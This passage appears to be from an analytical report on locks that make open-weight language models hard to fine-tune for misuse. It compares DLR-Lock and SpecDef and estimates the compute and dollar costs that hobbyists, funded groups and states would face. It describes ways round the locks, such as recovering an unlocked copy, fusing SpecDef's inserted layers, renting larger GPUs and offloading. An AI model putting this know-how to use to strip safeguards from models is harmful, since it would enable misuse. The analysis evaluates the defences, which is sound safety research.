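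Lowering perplexity by the last two points took about as much computation as all the reduction before that. If each step took as long as a fine-tuning step on the locked model, 300,000 steps would take about 440 hours on one H100 with untuned software, or 83 hours with compiled software. A company that can pretrain a language model can afford that much GPU time.

Locking could take much more computation for larger models. If the fixed token budget explains the losses on MMLU, an 8-billion-parameter model might need about 13 times as many tokens as the 0.6-billion-parameter one, with each token taking about 13 times as much computation. Locking would then take nearly 180 times as much computation. The computation needed for compute-optimal pretraining grows at the same rate, so locking would still take about a seventh as much as pretraining.

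The provider probably can't avoid this expense by building the DLR-Nets into the model from the start. When Sakamoto and colleagues skipped the block-by-block phase, they got worse results at every budget and concluded that the lock has to be added after pretraining. A provider would also have to repeat the process for each new version it releases.

### SpecDef's savings and its side effects

SpecDef, the lock that makes training unstable by raising the curvature of the loss, takes far less time to apply than DLR-Lock. It works on the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest of these values in a few chosen matrices by some factor, then inserts an extra layer after each matrix to shrink the same directions by the same factor. The model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors,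 so the provider needs no training text or distillation.

Rosati and colleagues report that applying SpecDef to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, takes less than 15 seconds. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, SpecDef took 20 seconds, while IMMA, an older defence that trains the model against simulated fine-tuning, took 343 seconds. SpecDef also has very little effect on quality. With multipliers from 1,000 to 1 billion, a language model's scores on MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande changed by no more than one point, and most stayed the same or rose slightly. SpecDef does much better than DLR-Lock on this measure of quality.

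The inserted layers use memory and computation every time the model runs. When Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef throughout SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, the model grew from 360 million to 876 million parameters. A provider can alter fewer layers so that users need less memory and computation, but the lock is then easier for an attacker to undo.

Quantization is another problem for those users. It stores weights in a coarser number format so that a model takes less memory, and people often rely on it to run open models on their own computers. Rosati and colleagues tried it as an attack on SpecDef and found that it immediately destroyed the model's numerical stability. A 4-bit format has only 16 levels, and simple quantization has to spread them over the enormously wide range that SpecDef creates. The researchers present this as a failed attack and give no scores, but someone who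 only wanted to fit the model on a laptop would end up with the same broken model.

That user could avoid the problem by first combining each inserted layer with the one it compensates for, which Rosati and colleagues acknowledge is possible. Doing so also removes the lock, so people with no interest in misuse would have a reason to publish unlocked copies. It is unclear whether DLR-Lock has a similar problem, because Sakamoto and colleagues timed their models in a 16-bit format and report no tests of quantized ones.

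### The burden on legitimate fine-tuning

Both locks make fine-tuning harder whatever the training data contains. Sakamoto and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning the Apple models on several kinds of data. One was BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and answers, from which they kept the answers that most annotators had judged unsafe. The table gives the locked model's time to reach its lowest loss divided by the unlocked model's time to reach its own. For sentiment, the target was 90% accuracy instead.

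| Training data | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers (BeaverTails) | 39 | 17 | 17 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 47 | 27 | 17 |
| Source code | 38 | 20 | 24 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 29 | 30 | 27 |
| Film-review sentiment | 29 | 21 | 15 |

At the two smaller model sizes, the lock slowed training on ordinary instructions by at least as large a factor as it slowed training on unsafe answers. At 8 billion parameters, the two factors were about the same. All these times are for unoptimized software, and compilation would probably lower the ratios substantially, as it did for the locked Qwen3-0.6B.

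The lock may burden legitimate users more than skilled attackers, who choose the least demanding way around it. An engineer who follows a standard recipe may run out of memory, or training may diverge at a learning rate that works well on the unlocked model, as happened with Qwen3-0.6B. To avoid these problems, the engineer would have to learn the same techniques as a skilled attacker, and the project might not justify the effort.

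The researchers accept that the lock also increases the compute and memory needed for harmless fine-tuning. They argue that an attacker can't avoid this increase by choosing different data, whereas a lock aimed at particular harms might leave gaps. They also say that the lock restricts only fine-tuning, one of the four benefits they list for open weights, and does not affect portability, auditing or reuse as checkpoints.

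The first part of that defence is reasonable, but the second is too generous, because people who reuse a checkpoint usually do so to train it further. The lock would also make some safety audits more expensive, because they involve fine-tuning a model to find out how harmful it could become.

Legitimate users also have a reason to remove a general lock. In the earlier estimates, recovering an unlocked model from DLR-Lock saved compute overall after between 10 and 65 fine-tuning tasks. If even a small fraction of a popular model's derivatives started from a locked version, the compute they would save together would easily exceed the compute needed for recovery, and the provider would have to rely on its licence to stop users from sharing the unlocked model.

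SpecDef is more restrictive for users who leave it in place. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B with a multiplier of 10,000, training diverged within ten steps at all three learning rates they tried. An honest user would get no usable model without undoing the lock. Rosati and colleagues call it a limitation that SpecDef affects training on all data, and suggest that later methods could resist training only on particular kinds of data.

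Another option is to give trusted users a secret that makes fine-tuning work better. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* tests this with a private mask that marks which weights an authorised user should train. On TinyLlama, fine-tuning with the mask did at least as well as fine-tuning without it across the GLUE language tasks, and clearly better on several. The researchers say the mask only partly makes up for the damage the lock does to fine-tuning, so even an authorised user may get a worse result than from an ordinary model. Every copy of the model uses the same mask, so the provider can't revoke it if one trusted user leaks it.

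A provider that uses DLR-Lock still has the original weights, and could fine-tune them for a trusted customer or supply them under contract. The customer would avoid the slower training and the lost knowledge, but the provider would have to decide whom to trust, much as it would with a closed model. If the customer wanted to publish the adapted model, the provider would have to lock it again, which for Qwen3-0.6B takes as much computation as about 40 ordinary fine-tuning runs.

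## Estimates of attackers' budgets and of who is deterred

A lock that raises the cost of fine-tuning from 50 cents to $5 will deter hardly anyone, even though the increase is tenfold. The attacks measured so far on Qwen3-0.6B would cost between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars. Recovering an unlocked copy of a model with 8 billion parameters might cost several thousand dollars, but this is an untested extrapolation.

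### What the attacks cost in money

The estimates here convert FLOPs into dollars by assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOPs a second, about 40% of its rated maximum for 16-bit arithmetic, and rents for $4.50 an hour. The cloud company Nebius set that price for an H100 from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

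Other suppliers charge less. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) gives a market rate of nearly $3. SMM's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*, a Shanghai market report, lists a Beijing buyer's offer of a monthly rent equal to about 15 yuan (a little over $2) per processor per hour. An attacker who shops around could pay about half the amounts in the table.

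| Job | FLOPs | H100 hours | Cost at $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune unlocked 0.6B model, 41 million tokens | 1.5 × 10^17 | 0.1 | $0.50 |
| Recover an unlocked 0.6B model | 7.5 × 10^18 | 5.2 | $23 |
| Pretrain a 0.6B model, Chinchilla rule | 4.3 × 10^19 | 30 | $130 |
| Fine-tune unlocked 8B model, 41 million tokens | 2.0 × 10^18 | 1.4 | $6 |
| Recover an unlocked 8B model, if 2.5 billion tokens are enough | 1.2 × 10^20 | 82 | $370 |
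| Recover an unlocked 8B model, if it takes a fifth of pretraining | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1,070 | $4,800 |
| Pretrain an 8B model, Chinchilla rule | 7.7 × 10^21 | 5,300 | $24,000 |

The assumed speed is too high for the small model. On the unlocked Qwen3-0.6B, Sakamoto and colleagues measured 190 milliseconds for a compiled training step, or about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOPs a second. At that speed, the first job takes 16 minutes instead of 6 and costs $1.20. Recovery takes about 25 hours and costs $110, including the locked model's forward passes, which the table leaves out. Fine-tuning the locked model directly for the same number of steps takes about 1.4 hours and costs $6 with compiled software, or 7 hours and $33 without it. Larger models use more of a processor's capacity, so the assumed speed is more realistic at 8 billion parameters.

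The two recovery estimates for the 8B model differ by a factor of 13 because nobody knows how many tokens recovery would need. The higher estimate assumes the token count grows in proportion to the model's size, while the lower one assumes it stays the same. Adding the locked model's forward passes would raise the higher estimate to roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, or $6,900.

Sakamoto and colleagues argue that an attacker's best option depends on their budget. If the budget is less than the cost of locking the model, the best option is to fine-tune the locked model directly. With a larger budget, an attacker with several tasks should recover an unlocked copy, and one who can afford to pretrain or distill a comparable model should do that. For Qwen3-0.6B, the locking run costs about $20 at the assumed speed, and pretraining by the Chinchilla rule costs $130. Matching the quality of a model trained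 for much longer would cost more. Pretraining on 140 billion tokens, as Apple did for its own 0.6B model, would cost about $1,600. Even so, at this size an attacker with a modest budget can fall outside the lock's threat model.

### When a job does not fit in memory

An attacker can overcome slow training by waiting or paying more, but too little memory can be a hard limit, because a job that doesn't fit in memory stops with an error. DLR-Lock imposed this limit in the LoRA test without checkpointing, where every run failed on an 80 GB processor.

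An attacker can get around that memory limit by renting a larger processor. Hostinger's sales page, *ऑन-डिमांड जीपीयू किराए पर लें*, offers processors with 24 to 192 GB of memory, ready in about 30 seconds and billed by use. The failed LoRA job probably needed less than 100 GB, so it should fit on the largest of these, a B200. Nebius charges $8.50 an hour for a B200, which is $4 more than the attacker would pay for the original processor, and the B200 is also faster. Checkpointing would solve the same problem on the original processor but would require some extra computation.

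Chan and colleagues describe parameter offloading, in which software keeps a model's weights in a computer's ordinary memory and fetches each layer when the processor needs it. Ordinary memory costs less per gigabyte than the processor's own memory, but moving the data takes time.

Some memory requirements have nothing to do with the lock. Sakamoto and colleagues had to split their 8B model across two processors whether or not they had locked it, so a person with only one processor would have the same problem with the unlocked model.

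Memory remains a hard limit for people who can't rent hardware, or who don't want a cloud company to have a record of the job, because they have to use the machines they already have.

### A hobbyist, a funded group and a state

A hobbyist with an RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory, could not train either the locked or the unlocked version of Qwen3-0.6B with the four-passage batch from Apple's main test. Both versions peaked above 30 GB, even with checkpointing on the locked one. Training on one passage at a time should bring both down to between 12 and 17 GB, so the hobbyist would have to make the same adjustment with or without the lock.

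A 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's rated speed. At that ratio, recovering an unlocked 0.6B model would take about 31 hours, or 45 with the locked model's forward passes. The hobbyist could leave it running over a weekend. Someone without a card could rent one for a total of about $9 to $12, at the price of 1.92 yuan an hour given in SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*.

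At 8 billion parameters, the card's memory is a much tighter constraint. Full fine-tuning doesn't fit, whether or not the model is locked. A LoRA run on the locked model might just fit, because the weights take about 16 GB at 2 bytes each and the frozen DLR-Nets need about 3 GB for one passage with checkpointing. Owners of small cards usually save memory by quantizing the weights, but nobody has reported whether a DLR-Net still works well after that. Recovery would not fit, and at the higher estimate it would take nearly nine months even if it did. Of the three attackers, the lock most obstructs a hobbyist who insists on using one card at home.

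A group with $100,000 could buy about 22,000 H100 hours at the Nebius price, enough for around 15 recoveries of an 8B model at the higher estimate with forward passes included, or about four Chinchilla-rule pretraining runs. The group would also need people who understand the lock, and a few months of their pay could easily exceed the compute cost of one recovery.

This might change for larger models. If the number of tokens needed for recovery grows in proportion to model size, the cost grows with the square of that size, and recovering a 70B model would cost about $370,000. If 2.5 billion tokens were still enough, recovery would cost about $3,200. Only the higher cost would deter this group, so measuring recovery on even one larger model would be very informative.

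The most capable attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, are states that can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. That budget is for theft rather than fine-tuning, but it is more than 2,000 times the higher cost estimate for a 70B model. A state with its own AI developers could also train a comparable model itself.

### Which budget a defence should assume

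Before DLR-Lock existed, Domenic Rosati proposed a research programme on preventing models from learning chosen behaviours, in the post *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*. Rosati distinguished strong methods, which would make it impossible in principle to train a model on those behaviours, from weak ones, which would only make the training more expensive, and asked how anyone could guarantee how expensive it would be. DLR-Lock is a weak method in this sense.

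A commenter asked what attack budget Rosati had in mind. Rosati's group had tested its defence in an earlier paper with one pass over 10,000 examples, which the commenter called tiny compared with pretraining. The commenter thought a defence should assume a budget of at least $1 million, and perhaps much more, for open-source developers who want to remove a model's safety training. For China or a large terrorist group, the commenter thought it should assume 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. The commenter had worked on defending against this second kind of attacker and saw no promising way to make fine-tuning hard for attackers with so much money.

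Rosati agreed that this was a critical point and that the paper's attacks were "baby" sized. He also accepted that such defences would probably not affect anyone who could train a model from scratch, but he thought stopping everyone with fewer resources would still be valuable. He imagined a future in which models cost billions of dollars and governments can trace large training runs. Training from scratch would then be hard to hide, and a defence that forced attackers to spend nearly as much would be worth having.

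The DLR-Lock figures give each of them some support. Recovering the 0.6B model takes about a fifth of a Chinchilla-rule budget, which is above the commenter's range. It takes only 1.5% of the budget for Apple's longer pretraining, which is within reach of an attacker with 10% of the original budget. The community budget of $1 million is about 200 times the higher estimate for an 8B model, though the multiple would be much smaller for a much larger model if that estimate's assumptions held.

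The commenter's $1 million also seems a better estimate of a community's budget than of any single member's, because one person among many thousands of users can spend a few thousand dollars and share the result.

### How long a fixed ratio lasts

AI training becomes more efficient every year, which gradually lowers the cost of an attack. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a roughly threefold reduction each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a common scale of capability. Their estimates of the rate of improvement were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

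If g is the yearly gain in efficiency, an attack on the locked model will cost what an attack on the unlocked one costs today after

T = ln κ ÷ ln g years.

If κ is 6.4, the ratio of FLOPs in Apple's main test, T is 1.7 years for a threefold gain and 1.0 years for a sixfold gain. If κ is about 25, the ratio of GPU time for compiled software, T is between 1.8 and 2.9 years.

This calculation gives the time until the attack is as affordable as an ordinary fine-tuning run is now, but by then ordinary fine-tuning may also have become cheaper. An improvement that helps locked and unlocked models equally leaves κ unchanged, so the locked model would still be less attractive than an unlocked one, although less money would be involved.

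The efficiency estimates also concern pretraining, and fine-tuning may improve at a different rate. The estimates apply more directly to the ceiling that pretraining sets on a lock's strength. Suppose pretraining became three to six times more efficient in a year and fine-tuning did not improve. For a run of 41 million tokens, the ceiling would fall from a factor of about 300 to between 50 and 100 for a 0.6B model, and from 3,900 to between 650 and 1,300 for an 8B model.

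Improvements aimed at locked models would lower κ itself. The fast code that Sakamoto and colleagues wrote for DLR-Nets handles only the forward pass, so an attacker must rely on general compilation or write code for the backward pass. They argue that even handwritten code could not make the backward pass as fast, because it has to write each layer's full-width vector to memory and read it back. Even if they are right, handwritten code could still be much faster than what attackers have now, and one person could write it for everyone.

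Chan and colleagues mention research on zeroth-order optimizers, which avoid the backward pass by running the model forward several times to work out how to change the weights. Such a method would not need the activation memory that DLR-Lock relies on. Nobody has reported trying it on a locked model, and it might need so many more steps that it saves nothing.

Hardware has recently become more expensive for attackers. World Journal puts the H100's rental price at just under $2 an hour at the start of 2026, so the price had risen by about half by the time it approached $3. Data from another firm, in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, show a rise of 35% since January. If efficiency triples each year, a 50% price rise cancels about four and a half months of gains. But κ does not change, because the price of fine-tuning an unlocked model rises by the same proportion.

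### Unlocked alternatives

An attacker usually wants a result rather than a particular model, so the barrier is the smaller of the extra cost of adapting the locked model and the loss from switching to the best unlocked one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lock adds $5,000 to a project, but the attacker considers the locked model worth only $200 more than the best unlocked one. The lock then costs the attacker at most $200, and making it ten times more expensive to overcome would not raise that figure.

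An attacker who cares mainly about factual knowledge would lose less than three points on MMLU by choosing the unlocked Qwen3 1.7B model over the locked Qwen3 8B model. Each fine-tuning run would also take about a fifth as much computation. The loss would be larger on other tests.

That comparison makes the lock look more effective than it is, because it leaves out unlocked models of the same size. Alibaba publishes Qwen3-8B without a lock. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested the newer Qwen3.5-9B, another open-weight model of about the same size. If a provider released a locked model today with the abilities of Qwen3-8B, an attacker could download one of these instead.

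A lock matters more on a model that is clearly better than every open alternative, and how long that lead lasts depends on the provider's competitors. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update put open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and a new leading open model may have an even shorter lead over other open models. Once a rival releases an unlocked model that is good enough for attackers, the lock on the first model protects very little, even if nobody has broken it. Providers could make the protection last longer by all locking their models, but one company that declined would be enough to undermine this.

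Misuse that requires no training at all avoids the lock's cost entirely.

### The case for partial deterrence

A lock can be useful even if it deters only some attackers. Chan and colleagues describe a distribution of potential attackers by how much each would gain from misusing a model, net of cost. Cheaper fine-tuning raises everyone's net gain, so more people find misuse worthwhile. A lock should lower that gain and deter some of them.

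A lock that adds $5 to the cost of fine-tuning deters only people who expected a net gain of less than $5 without it. For Qwen3-0.6B that is presumably a small group, at least if money is the only consideration. Chan and colleagues also point out that cheaper fine-tuning can help defenders, and a lock removes some of that benefit.

The effort and skill required may deter casual attackers more than the expense does. Someone whose standard recipe fails on the locked model might give up. In Sakamoto and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, the highest of four learning rates made training diverge on the locked Qwen3-0.6B, but on the locked 1.7B model it caused only a temporary spike in the loss and then gave the best result of the four. Instability may therefore be a poor deterrent on larger models, although training was still slow. No study has observed how casual users respond to a locked model.

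Any deterrent effect would last only until someone published working settings or a recovered model. Casual attackers would benefit most, because they would no longer need the skill or the money. They can also use an unlocked model from the start, which takes less effort than learning about locks.

Delay is a second possible benefit. At the higher estimate, recovering an 8B model would take five to six days on a machine with eight H100s. An attacker who rented 64 H100s could finish in about 17 hours for roughly the same price, if the work divides evenly among them. Computing time therefore adds a few days at most. Working out how to attack an unfamiliar architecture could take longer, perhaps weeks, but nobody has measured how long. A delay of a few weeks would mostly just postpone the harm unless defenders used the time, for example to fix software flaws that the model might help attackers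 exploit.

The third argument, that a lock forces attackers into larger jobs that cloud companies or governments might notice, is unconvincing at the model sizes tested so far. The Beijing buyer in SMM's report wanted at least 16 machines. With eight GPUs each, 16 machines provide about 92,000 GPU-hours a month. Recovering an 8B model would take little more than 1% of that, even at the higher estimate, so an overseer looking for unusually large jobs would have no reason to pick it out.

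The argument is stronger in the future Rosati described. If a model cost $1 billion to pretrain and recovery took a fifth of that, an attacker would need about 44 million GPU-hours at today's price, or nearly 500 times the Beijing buyer's monthly order. At 1.5% of pretraining, recovery would still take 3.3 million GPU-hours, which would be hard to hide from a cloud company that was looking for it. But an attacker with one small task could fine-tune the locked model directly, without running a job that large.
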